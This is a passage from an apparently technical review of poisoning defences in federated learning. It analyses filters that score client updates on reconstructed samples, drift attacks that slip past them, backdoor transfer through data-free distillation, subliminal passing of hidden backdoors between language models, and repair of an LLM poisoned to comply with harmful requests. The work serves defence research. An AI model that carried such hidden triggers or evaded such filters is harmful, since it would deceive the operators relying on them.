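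Reconstructed samples cannot replace the verified examples. If the server trained one model on each half of the machine-parts clients and reconstructed samples from each model by inversion, each model would do best on the samples reconstructed from it.

In *LiD-FL*, Liu, Shan and colleagues let clients choose instead. The server keeps a list of $q$ models, picks one at random and has a random client train it further, which adds a new candidate to the list. Every client then votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own data, and the server drops the model with the fewest votes. If there are three candidates, the one with the fewest votes has at most a third of them, so a model chosen by all the honest clients survives if they make up 40% of the total. Liu and colleagues prove that one good model remains with high probability when clients hold similar data. However, the server can't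 tell which one it is.

### A sudden attack on a clean model

The swap argument applies only if attackers match the honest clients' contribution over all of training. The generator-based filter's results on nearly IID data showed that a majority in one round is not enough.

The same memory can help against a sudden attack. Suppose all 100 clients behave honestly for 100 rounds, and then 60 of them start to send models trained on swapped labels. A median would fall on the attackers' side because they are the majority. Samples reconstructed from the round-100 model still reflect the old labels, so the attackers' models should score badly on those samples.

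The server has to assume that honest data do not change abruptly. If 60 factories install new cameras on the same day, their honest updates may also score badly. If the server accepts some of the malicious updates, it will reconstruct its next set of samples from a partly poisoned model.

### Slow drift

An attacker who knows the filter can avoid any sudden change. Consider a model with a single parameter $w$, whose best value is 0. The server accepts any update within 0.1 of the current model. In each round, honest clients (70%) move the parameter 10% of the way back to zero, and malicious clients (30%) submit a value 0.1 above the current one. The server averages them all:

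$$w_{t+1} = 0.7 \times 0.9\,w_t + 0.3\,(w_t + 0.1) = 0.93\,w_t + 0.03$$

The parameter stops moving at 0.03/0.07, or about 0.43, which is more than four times the margin. The margin limits each update but not the total change, because the reference moves with the model.

If the server keeps its reference fixed at 0, the malicious clients can submit at most 0.1, and the parameter settles at 0.08. The table shows both cases from a clean start.

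| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference follows the model | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Reference stays at 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

However, a frozen reference set can make the server reject honest updates. Suppose all the clients are honest and new data move the best value to 1. Their first updates, at 0.1, are just within the server's limit, but it rejects the next ones, at 0.19, so the model stays at 0.1. With a moving reference, it would reach 1. SafeFL's filter is less rigid because it compares the clients' losses with each other instead of applying a fixed limit, but its samples still date from the first rounds.

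In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed almost the same problem in network security. Their detector accepts a data point if it lies within a radius $r$ of the average of recent points, and then updates the average. If an attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the points, the expected shift in the average is at most $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii. With an average over ten points and a radius of 1, each attacking point moves the average by 0.1 and each honest point at zero moves it 10% of the way back to zero, so the bound is again 0.43 when the attacker supplies 30% of the points.

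At $\nu = 0.5$, the bound reaches one radius, and beyond that distance the detector starts to reject honest points at zero. The one-parameter model has the same kind of threshold at $w = 1$. Above it, an honest step back is larger than 0.1, so the server accepts only the malicious updates and $w$ grows without limit. Kloft and Laskov prevent this by reloading a safe state whenever the detector rejects too many honest points. A federated server can't easily do the same, because it doesn't know which rejected clients were honest.

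They also examined how much memory helps when the attacker supplies all the new data. If the detector averages over a fixed number $n$ of points, moving it by three radii takes $3n$ malicious points. If it keeps every point, that takes about $19n$, but the detector also adapts much more slowly to legitimate changes. In tests on recorded web traffic with a window of 250 points, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of that number before the detector accepted an attack.

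### Backdoors

The drift stops at 0.43 only because honest clients pull the parameter back. If they pulled it back by 1% per round instead of 10%, the drift would settle at 4.3. If they did not pull it back, the drift would grow by 0.03 every round without limit.

A backdoor can be close to this last case. Honest clients have few or no images with the trigger, so their training does little to correct the model's response to it. The backdoor also barely changes the model's outputs on clean samples, which gives the attackers a wider margin. Once the backdoor is in the global model, a new update agrees with the reference if it preserves the backdoor and gains nothing by removing it. The reconstructed samples could expose the backdoor if the trigger reappeared in them, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

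### The first rounds

If an attack starts in the first round, the server has no clean model to use as a reference. Even without an attack, the initial weights are random, so samples computed from them contain no information about the clients' data.

The scores in that round mostly measure how far a client has moved the model. The generator searches for images on which the current model has very low loss, so almost any large change, honest or malicious, will raise that loss. A client that returns the random model unchanged gets the best score. This may explain how the filter can catch crude attacks early on, since multiplying an update by four or five moves the model further than honest training does. An attacker who sends a reversed update of normal size would be harder to catch.

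The published detection rates don't show whether the filter works in the first round. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, attackers are active from the start, and with 30% malicious clients the server receives about 600 malicious updates over 200 rounds. The detection rate would still round to 1.00 if the filter missed two or three of them. The first round contains three malicious updates on average, so the filter could miss most of them without changing the reported rate.

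A series of global models becomes informative earlier in training than a single model does. *DYNAFED* found that samples made from the first 10 or 15 global models already sped up training, while FedGen's generator helped only late. But the server needs another defence while it collects these models. Dou and colleagues explain that SafeFL's early clustering assumes that most clients are honest and that honest models resemble each other.

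In their tests, every client took part in every round, so the honest majority never changed. That majority would be less dependable if the server drew ten clients from 100 each round, as in Zafar and colleagues' experiments. If 30 of the 100 were malicious, there would be about a 98% chance that attackers made up at least half of the draw in at least one of the first 25 rounds, and a 63% chance that they held a strict majority in at least one. If the attackers form the largest group in such a round, the server stores the model they produced, and the frozen samples carry its influence into every later round.

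## Do backdoors and other tainted behaviour pass into the samples?

Backdoors can pass into the samples, at least for image classifiers. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built ten classifiers, each with a different backdoor, and used each as the teacher for a new student network. Students that learned from clean photographs did not pick up the backdoors. When students learned from data-free samples instead, three to eight of the ten backdoors transferred with an attack success rate above 90%, depending on the method.

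### Ten backdoored teachers

Hong and colleagues trained each teacher, a small image network called WideResNet-16-2, on CIFAR-10 with a trigger in a tenth of the images. The teachers classified 90.5% to 93.9% of clean test images correctly, and the attacks succeeded on at least 94.3% of triggered ones. The students were smaller networks of the same family.

One group of students was trained to match the teacher's outputs on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The others were trained with data-free methods: ZSKT, CMI and a method that cuts patches out of a single large image unrelated to CIFAR-10. The table gives each student's accuracy on clean images and then its attack success rate, both in per cent. ABD is Hong and colleagues' countermeasure, explained below.

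| Trigger | Clean images | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 74.6 / 4.3 | 71.9 / 96.9 | 68.3 / 0.7 |
| Trojan, 3×3 square | 72.9 / 1.7 | 80.9 / 96.8 | 71.7 / 33.3 |
| Trojan, watermark | 77.5 / 11.1 | 82.7 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 22.5 |
| Blend | 78.0 / 4.3 | 77.0 / 74.4 | 71.5 / 23.1 |
| Trojan, 8×8 square | 72.6 / 17.8 | 80.5 / 57.2 | 75.2 / 9.3 |
| BadNets, square | 76.2 / 9.1 | 80.8 / 37.8 | 77.9 / 1.9 |
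| Clean-label | 69.4 / 2.1 | 76.8 / 17.5 | 67.4 / 10.2 |
| L0-invisible | 79.2 / 3.7 | 72.8 / 8.3 | 69.4 / 0.0 |
| L2-invisible | 77.2 / 1.2 | 82.0 / 0.3 | 70.7 / 1.9 |
| Sig | 77.4 / 0.0 | 77.9 / 0.0 | 72.2 / 0.0 |

With the BadNets grid, a pattern in the corner of the image, the attack success rate was 96.9% for the ZSKT student and 4.3% for the student trained with real photographs. The ZSKT student was also less accurate on clean images, so closer copying of the teacher alone does not explain how the data-free students acquired backdoors. Triggers that spread over the whole image, such as Sig and the L2-invisible pattern, hardly passed to them.

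More realistic samples did not stop backdoors from reaching the student. CMI produces clearer images and more accurate students than ZSKT, but the BadNets square had a 95.9% success rate in the student with CMI, against 37.8% with ZSKT. Whether a backdoor passed to the student depended more on the dataset and the teacher. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, every attack that Hong and colleagues tried passed through ZSKT. With a deeper teacher on CIFAR-10, the success rate of the BadNets grid in the student fell to 4.6%.

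### Why a search for disagreement can find triggers

ZSKT trains its generator to raise the divergence between the teacher's and the student's outputs. Suppose there are two classes, and the student has already learned most of the ordinary task but not the backdoor. On a clean image, the teacher gives the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the divergence is 0.04. With the trigger added, the teacher's probabilities change to 0.01 and 0.99 while the student's stay the same, so the divergence rises to 1.54.

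Hong and colleagues write this as an inequality. For an image $x_0$, a trigger $\delta$, a teacher $T$ and a student $S$ that ignores the trigger,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(T(x_0+\delta)\,\|\,S(x_0)\big) \ \ge\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(T(x_0)\,\|\,S(x_0)\big)$$

The inequality can fail if the student wrongly assigns $x_0$ to the attacker's class, but it should usually hold once the student is fairly good. By then the backdoor is one of the largest remaining differences between the two networks, so a trigger would satisfy the generator's objective, although gradient steps might not reach one.

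The generator in Zafar and colleagues' filter is trained only to minimise the label loss, without a student model. A backdoor could still affect its samples. If the server requests the attacker's class, adding a few trigger pixels may lower the loss faster than producing the outline of a bird. This is an inference, because neither group tested that filter's samples for triggers.

### Tainted labels

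The patches come from a single image, contain no trigger, and are made without using the teacher. Even so, both backdoors passed to the student, with success rates of 100% for the watermark and 99.6% for the BadNets grid. The student must therefore have learned them from the teacher's outputs on those patches.

Hong and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs partly activate the same internal features as the trigger. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs on triggered images from its outputs on clean ones, then applied it to the distillation samples. The classifier flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark as for the L0-invisible trigger, which does not pass to the student. The results for generated images were unclear, so the mechanism there is still uncertain.

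A server therefore gains little by replacing generated images with noise or public pictures if the global model still supplies the labels.

Tainted inputs can also backdoor a student when the teacher is clean. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, slightly altered images of deer until a clean teacher classified them as frogs, added a small white square, and kept the images that the teacher still classified as frogs. Students trained on a set containing these images learned to associate the square with frogs. An attacker cannot insert images into a set that the server computes by itself, but could if the server adds outside data.

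### What a tainted sample does to a score

None of these experiments scored client updates, so the consequences for a validation set are inferences. Those consequences depend on whether a sample contains the trigger and on its label.

| Sample | Update with the backdoor | Update without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, true label | Correct | Correct |
| Trigger, attacker's label | Correct | Wrong |
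| Trigger, true label | Wrong | Correct |

Suppose the server has 100 samples, and six of those labelled "bird" show little more than the trigger. A client whose model keeps the backdoor gets 95 right. A client whose model is equally accurate on the other 94 samples but no longer has the backdoor gets 89. If the server accepts only updates that score above the mean of 92, it rejects the one without the backdoor. Honest clients rarely remove a backdoor by accident, so the larger danger is that such samples would hinder any deliberate attempt to remove one.

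Samples without triggers avoid this error but don't reveal the backdoor. The students trained to match their teacher's outputs on 10,000 clean photographs had attack success rates of at most 17.8%, while every teacher's was above 94%. A hundred reconstructed samples are unlikely to distinguish such a student from its teacher.

Only a triggered sample with its true label ranks the two updates correctly. A poisoned model does not supply that label by itself, because it assigns triggered images to the attacker's class.

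### Suppressing backdoors during distillation

Hong and colleagues' countermeasure, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), first tries to keep triggers out of the samples, then removes any backdoor the student has still learned.

The first part uses a difference in how networks process ordinary images and triggers. Each layer produces many feature maps, called channels. Recognising an ordinary object involves a large number of them, whereas a backdoor usually relies on a few very active ones. ABD randomly reorders the channels in the last five convolutional layers. This tends to ruin ordinary predictions but often leaves the backdoor working. With $\tilde{T}$ for the shuffled teacher, the suspicion score of a sample is

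$$s(x) = \log D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde{T}(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score means that shuffling changed the prediction little, which suggests a trigger. In one test, a triggered image had a lower score than a clean one in 98.4% of random pairs. ABD changes the generator's objective to discourage samples with low scores. With fixed patches, it instead gives suspicious samples less weight.

The second part, self-retrospection, takes place late in training. It searches for one small pattern $\delta$ that changes the student's outputs on many samples at once, and trains the student, with parameters $\theta$, to ignore it:

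$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(S(x_i)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

With ABD, the attack success rate fell below 30% for nine of the ten triggers, but the average accuracy of the students also fell, from 78.3% to 72.3%. ABD lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 70.7% even for the L2-invisible backdoor, which had not passed to the student without ABD.

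Neither shuffling nor self-retrospection is reliable alone. When Hong and colleagues used random shuffles without checking them first, the success rate fell to 0.3% for the BadNets grid but only to 57.0% for the watermark. With self-retrospection alone, the rates were 76.2% and 44.1%. The full method therefore tests shuffles on a set of synthetic samples until one passes, up to a limit of eight. About 22% of shuffles pass. If the tries are independent, all eight fail about 14% of the time, and the student has to rely on self-retrospection.

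Hong and colleagues also drop the shuffling if it lowers clean accuracy too much. A server without clean images cannot measure this. A more basic difficulty for update scoring is that self-retrospection repairs a student model, not the samples. Shuffling does change the samples, but at best it makes them trigger-free. Scoring updates on trigger-free samples no longer favours the backdoor, but it doesn't detect it either.

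### Recovering triggers on purpose

If a search can find the trigger in a poisoned model, a defender can use the same search to detect the backdoor. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this without any training data. It relies on a backdoor making an unusually small change enough to move images from every other class into the attacker's class.

DeepInspect first uses model inversion to make substitute images for every class. It then trains a generator $G(z, t)$, which takes noise $z$ and a target class $t$ and produces a pattern to add to those images. The main parts of its loss are

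$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log f_t(x + G(z,t))\big] \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\ \|G(z,t)\|_1 - c)\big]$$

where $f_t$ is the probability that the inspected model gives to class $t$. The first term asks the pattern to move images into the class, and the second penalises patterns larger than $c$. Another term discourages images that look artificial to the inspected model. Chen and colleagues choose the weights so that the patterns succeed at least 95% of the time.

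Finally, DeepInspect looks for a class whose pattern is much smaller than those of the other classes. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 16, 85, 90, 95, 98, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 115. The median is 100. The five values below it deviate by 84, 15, 10, 5 and 2, and the median of these deviations is 10. DeepInspect multiplies this by 1.4826 to estimate a standard deviation of 14.8. The smallest pattern is 84/14.8, or 5.7, estimated standard deviations below the median. This exceeds the cutoff of 2, so DeepInspect flags that class.

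Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoored model, from digit classifiers to face recognition with 2,622 identities. Every backdoored model exceeded the cutoff and every clean one stayed below it. The cutoff itself does not guarantee this separation. If the sizes were independent and normally distributed, the test would flag at least one class in a clean ten-class model about 21% of the time, and in a clean 43-class model about 63% of the time. A server that repeated the test in every round would need a stricter cutoff or much more evidence about clean models.

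Later researchers found other weaknesses. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) says DeepInspect performs worse in some situations because it lacks training data. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a follow-up to DeepInspect, names its running time on large models as the main drawback. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that attackers can also design backdoors to evade trigger recovery.

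The data-free detector in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) starts from noise images and looks for changes that produce abnormally high activity in particular neurons. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DISTIL* that ordinary pixel searches give no assurance that a recovered pattern is a real trigger. Their data-free detector instead searches inside a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator. Like the language model in UniDFKD, the diffusion model brings in information from outside the federation.

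If the server recovers a backdoor's trigger, it could use it to make the samples that a poisoned model does not supply. It would add the trigger to reconstructed images of classes other than the backdoor's target and keep their original labels. Updates that preserve the backdoor would then score worse. This would not work for every backdoor, because DeepInspect looks for a pattern that it can add to any image, and some backdoors instead use a feature of real objects, such as the racing stripes on cars in the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

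### Hidden traits in generated text

Language models can pass on behaviour through text with no visible connection to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the best-known example (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this happened when both models came from the same base model, but not when a Qwen model learned from numbers written by GPT-4.1. Federated clients meet the condition of a shared base model because they all start each round from the same global model.

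Dubiński and colleagues showed that backdoors can pass in this way. They trained a teacher model to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences. Student models trained on about 90,000 of these sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names. The teacher's rate on female names was 95.5%. The sequences contained no names and no French, so removing suspicious text would not have stopped the backdoor from passing to the students.

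However, the conditions favoured transfer. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, and the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student that received only the tokens needed 50 times as many sequences and reached 17.0% at best.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disappears when all of a model's weights are trained. It appears with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small additional matrices instead, and only for some matrix sizes. It also depends on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt from its training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original rate of 8.9%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues,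 2026) also reports that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained, and that more data strengthens it. A federation that uses LoRA to reduce communication may therefore still be exposed.

In *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026) use the effect for federated training. Clients send the server only their updated models' outputs on random inputs, and the server trains a shared model to reproduce them. On MNIST, accuracy was 96.83%, compared with 97.34% for FedAvg, so random inputs can transfer most of what the clients have learned. Fenoglio and colleagues did not test malicious clients, but there is no obvious reason why only harmless behaviour would transfer.

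Their analysis also helps explain when samples can reveal a backdoor. Let $\bar\delta$ be the average change that the clients have made to the global model's parameters. Close to that model, the server's training loss for a change $\delta$ is approximately a constant plus

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta-\bar\delta)^\top H\,(\delta-\bar\delta), \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top C(x)\,J(x)\big]$$

Here $J(x)$ gives the effect of each parameter on the outputs for input $x$, and $C(x)$ weights these effects using the model's current probabilities. Minimising this loss recovers the clients' average change, including any malicious part, except in directions where $H\delta = 0$. Changes in those directions do not affect the outputs on these inputs.

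The same matrix applies to scoring. If the server labels its samples with the global model's probabilities, a small update $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. For the two-feature classifier with weights $(2,0)$, the harmful change $(0,3)$ gives $H\delta = 0$ on samples whose second feature is 0, so it doesn't worsen the attacker's score. Inputs that cover more directions could reveal more changes, but if the global model is already poisoned, they also transmit more of its behaviour. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), rich random inputs transferred hidden traits much better than structured data did.

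### Repair data from the attacked model

A language model can also write training data on request, which a server can use to repair the model. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, simulated ten clients that trained a shared Llama2-7B model to follow instructions. Three of them trained it to comply with harmful requests. Six existing defences that compare updates raised the share of answers that an automated judge considered safe by at most 5.4 percentage points. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer directly and in detail, so their updates look alike.

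The defence repairs the final model and leaves the updates alone. The server fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which include harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. These examples come from an existing dataset, an outside language model or the attacked model. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that the judge rated safe. The column headings list the honest clients' data first, then the source of the malicious data.

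| | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 43.3 |
| Attack, no repair | 26.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Repair with existing data | 44.2 | 17.5 | 34.3 | 13.3 |
| Repair with an outside model's data | 84.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 72.5 |
| Repair with the attacked model's data | 72.9 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 62.1 |

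By this measure, the attacked model's own data made it safer than it would have been without the attack. On a simpler test, which checks answers for set phrases, the repaired models scored only 52% to 76%, compared with 79% to 83% without an attack. Their helpfulness scores were also slightly lower than before the repair. Using an outside model gave safer results in every setting, by 10 to 24 points on the judge's measure.

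Self-repair is possible here because the server contributes its own information. When it asks the attacked model to answer a harmful request, it adds a reminder that the request is unsafe, and the model can still respond safely when reminded. The server could also use the resulting examples to score client updates by measuring each model's loss on the safe answers, though Ye and colleagues did not try this.

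A hidden trigger would be harder to deal with, because the server has to know what to include in its requests. In the experiment with French answers, it would need to use female names and recognise that French was the wrong response. Requests without names would produce ordinary English answers, and training on those would not directly counteract the backdoor.

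## How reliable are scores on reconstructed samples?

A server without real validation data cannot tell whether its reconstructed samples give the right scores. Researchers can check this in a simulated federation, where they have the real data and know which clients are malicious. The right test is to score the same updates by the same rule on both real held-out images and reconstructed samples, and compare the outcomes.

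### The comparison test

The researcher saves every model that the clients return and sets aside real images that no client has trained on. Both validation sets should have the same number of images per class. For each round, the researcher then computes the share of honest–malicious pairs that the scores put in the right order:

$$A = \frac{1}{|H|\,|M|}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{j \in M} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

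Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $M$ is the set of malicious ones, and $s_i$ is the score of client $i$. Perfect scoring gives 1 and random scoring gives about 0.5.

Suppose three honest updates score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80 on real images, and two malicious ones score 0.70 and 0.60. The honest update scores higher in all six honest-malicious pairs, so $A$ is 1. On reconstructed samples, the honest updates score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.72, and the malicious ones score 0.80 and 0.40. Five of the six pairs are still in the right order, so $A$ is 0.83. A filter that accepts every score above the mean would make no mistakes on the real images, but on the reconstructed samples it would reject one honest update and accept one malicious one. The test therefore has to compare the filter's decisions as well as the rankings.

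A third validation set, made up of real images labeled by the global model, would help to explain any difference. Errors in the scores on this set would come from the labels, while errors that appear only on the reconstructed samples would come from the images.

Scores on reconstructed samples and clean real images can agree perfectly even when both fail to reveal a backdoor, so the researcher also needs real images with the trigger and their true labels. Saved updates cannot show how errors build up, because each decision changes the next global model. Measuring that buildup requires complete training runs with each validation set.

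Neither Dou and colleagues nor Zafar and colleagues report such a comparison. The closest evidence is from Dou and colleagues, who plot each client's loss on SafeFL's synthetic samples in round 750, for six attacks and five datasets. Malicious models have clearly higher losses than honest ones, which is encouraging for a frozen reference set because the server made the samples about 720 rounds earlier. But the plots cover only one round and don't show losses on real images for comparison.

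SafeFL's other experiments vary its settings, but none replaces the synthetic samples with real ones. In one experiment, the server selected 20% to 80% of the clients in each round, and SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.91 and 1.00.

Results from the generator-based filter suggest that scores may rank updates well even when they are poor estimates of accuracy. On nearly IID CIFAR-10 data with attackers present, the mean threshold accepted most honest updates, while the fixed threshold accepted almost none. Honest updates apparently scored well above malicious ones but below the fixed threshold that Zafar and colleagues had chosen. A server can use such scores to compare clients within a round, but treating them as accuracies is risky.

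### SafeFL against FLTrust

SafeFL's lead over FLTrust cannot replace this test, because the decision rules differ as well as the data. The published comparison covers two of the four possible combinations:

| | Compare directions | Compare losses |
|---|---|---|
| Real samples | FLTrust | Missing |
| Reconstructed samples | Missing | SafeFL |

The two rules can disagree on the same data. In the earlier one-parameter example, the global model is at 0.9, an honest client moves it to 1.22, and the loss on the synthetic pair is $(w - 2.5)^2$. Suppose a client multiplies the honest step by 16 and returns 6.02. FLTrust's rule gives the client full trust because the step points in the right direction, and shortens the step to a normal length. A loss filter rejects the update because its loss is 12.4, compared with 1.6 for the honest client. Both rules protect the model, but only the loss filter's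 rejection counts as a detection.

Detection accuracy is also a crude measure of FLTrust, because Dou and colleagues count a client as accepted if its update has any positive alignment with the server's. An attacker with a cosine similarity of 0.05 therefore counts as a complete miss, though FLTrust would give it very little weight. With no attackers present on CIFAR-10, FLTrust flagged 18% of honest clients under this rule, while SafeFL-CL flagged none. Better samples and the acceptance rule might each explain part of that difference.

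### When the global model supplies the labels

The generator-based filter fits its samples to the global model, so the model scores almost perfectly on them regardless of its accuracy on real data. An honest client's update that corrects the global model's mistakes can therefore only lower this score.

Suppose inputs have one feature $x$, spread evenly between −4 and 4, and the true class is 1 when $x$ is above 1. The global model wrongly puts the boundary at 0, so it misclassifies everything between 0 and 1. The server generates five samples that the model assigns to class 1, at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 2 and 3, and five that it assigns to class 0, at −0.5, −1, −2, −3 and −4. Three clients return models:

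| Client | Boundary | Score on the samples | Accuracy on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, corrects part of the error | 0.6 | 0.80 | 95.0% |
| Returns the global model unchanged | 0 | 1.00 | 87.5% |
| Malicious, makes the error worse | −0.4 | 1.00 | 82.5% |

The honest model correctly assigns the samples at 0.2 and 0.5 to class 0, but the server marks both answers wrong. The mean score is 0.93, so the adaptive threshold rejects the honest client and accepts the other two. On real data, the mean accuracy is 88.3%, and the same rule would accept only the honest client.

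Using only samples further from the boundary would avoid this error, but the scores would no longer distinguish the clients. If every sample were more than 1 away from the global model's boundary, all three clients would score 1.00. Detecting a small harmful shift requires samples close to the boundary, where a small correction also lowers a client's score.

The bias is easy to quantify when the server has real inputs but takes their labels from the global model. Let $a$ be the global model's true accuracy. Let $f$ be the share of inputs on which an update fixes a mistake, $h$ the share on which it breaks a correct answer, and $c$ the share on which it replaces one wrong answer with another. Then

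$$\text{true accuracy} = a + f - h, \qquad \text{score} = 1 - f - h - c$$

Correcting one of the global model's answers lowers the score by the same amount as breaking one. If the global model is 80% accurate, an update that fixes 6% of the answers, breaks 2% and changes no others raises accuracy to 84% and scores 0.92. An update that only breaks 5% of the answers lowers accuracy to 75% but scores higher, at 0.95.

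An update can only fix mistakes that the global model makes, so $f$ is at most $1 - a$. The bias is negligible for a digit classifier with 99% accuracy, but it could be larger than the effect of an attack when accuracy is 60%, early in training or on a hard task.

Filters that compare clients with each other avoid some of this problem. If all honest clients correct the same mistakes, their scores and the mean fall together. A client is most at risk of being filtered out when it corrects mistakes the others don't.

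SafeFL is less exposed to this problem because its labels come from past training steps rather than the current model. In the one-parameter example, an honest step forward therefore scores better than no change. The samples still favour whatever the model was learning in the first 25 rounds. An honest client that improves something learned much later may gain little in score.

### Rare classes and unusual clients

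Suppose one client has most of the examples of a class that makes up 1% of the federation's data. The global model's accuracy on this class is zero. The client's update raises it to 80% but lowers accuracy on the other nine classes by three percentage points. Mean accuracy, with all ten classes weighted equally, rises by 5.3 points. If the rare class is missing from the reconstructed samples, the server measures only the three-point drop.

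Real validation data would not necessarily help this client. If the server drew real images at their natural frequency, the update would still appear to lower accuracy by about 2.2 points. The comparison test should therefore report results for each class, so that a problem caused by the mix of classes is not attributed to the reconstruction.

The same caution applies to honest clients with unusual data. With no attackers, the generator-based filter's mean threshold accepted 74% of honest Fashion-MNIST updates at a Dirichlet alpha of 100, 72% at 10 and 62% at 1, before the collapse at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the share stayed close to 60% over the same range. Poor generated images may explain the falling acceptance on Fashion-MNIST, but real images might lead to the same rejections, because clients with few kinds of clothing return models that are worse at recognizing the other kinds.

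Dou and colleagues tested whether SafeFL's synthetic data make the global model less fair. CIFAR-10 has no sensitive attribute such as sex, so they divided its classes into odd- and even-numbered groups. With three classes per client, the gap in equalised odds (lower is fairer) was 0.76 to 0.82 for SafeFL and 0.79 for plain averaging.

This result is weak evidence about unusual clients. Equalised odds compares a model's predictions for examples from two groups that have the same true label. Here the two groups share no labels, so it is unclear what the number measures. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are also equally common overall, so the test cannot show what happens to a rare class.

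### What the "adaptive" attack tested

An informed attacker is a harder test of a filter than an unusual honest client. Dou and colleagues include an "adaptive attack", in which the attacker knows every client's model and the server's defence. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients. The defence FreqFed looks for malicious clients in the frequency patterns of their model weights.

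| Method | Detection accuracy | Model accuracy under attack | Model accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFL-CL | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| SafeFL-ML | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| FedREDefense | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FreqFed | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| FLTrust | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

SafeFL-CL scored 0.94 to 0.97 across five datasets. On CIFAR-10, its detection accuracy was 0.91 when 40% of the clients were malicious and 0.92 when each client had only three classes. Other results suggest that the published tables swap the two error rates. If so, SafeFL-CL missed 3% of malicious clients and rejected 6% of honest ones. FLTrust missed 37% and rejected 27%.

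Better detection did not always produce a much better model. SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy was 13 points higher than FreqFed's, but its final model was only one point more accurate. The malicious updates that FreqFed let through evidently did little harm.

The published description of the attack does not support the idea that it targeted the synthetic samples, although its name suggests this. Dou and colleagues say that they followed the method of a paper by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that predates SafeFL. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes that method as limiting how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes it as adding a fixed disturbance to the normal average and choosing its size to shift the result as much as possible.

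Both accounts concern the distance between updates, while SafeFL evaluates updates by their loss on synthetic samples. The attackers may have used SafeFL's decisions to choose the size of the perturbation, but the paper describes no objective that would keep the loss on the synthetic set low. The result of 0.95 is therefore good evidence that SafeFL works against an attacker who hides among the honest updates, but weak evidence that it works against one who also tries to keep that loss low.

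### Samples that attackers can compute too

Real held-out images can stay secret, but a malicious client that receives the global model can compute samples much like the server's.

SafeFL's samples require the early global models, but attackers receive those too, since by default every client gets every model. If the server instead drew ten of 100 clients per round and 30 of the 100 were malicious and colluding, the attackers would on average miss fewer than one of the first 25 models. The samples then stay fixed for the rest of training, so the attackers have more than a thousand rounds to use what they have computed.

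A model can also change in many ways without changing its score on a set of 100 samples. On a ten-class problem, the model produces 1,000 output values for those samples, while the ResNet-20 network in the CIFAR-10 experiments has about 270,000 parameters. For small updates, keeping all the outputs unchanged imposes at most 1,000 linear conditions on the parameters, so at least 269,000 independent directions of change have no effect on the score.

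The same count applies to 100 real images, but an attacker who has never seen them doesn't know which directions are safe, and an arbitrary harmful update will probably change some of the outputs.

Despite this argument, the attack might not work. The attackers' samples would differ from the server's because both searches start from random noise. A change to the model that doesn't alter its outputs on the samples may also do little harm on real inputs, if changes to the model affect its outputs on both in similar ways. An experiment could measure both effects by giving attackers their own reconstructed set and checking how well a low loss on it carries over to the server's set.

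### Synthetic data on the attacker's side

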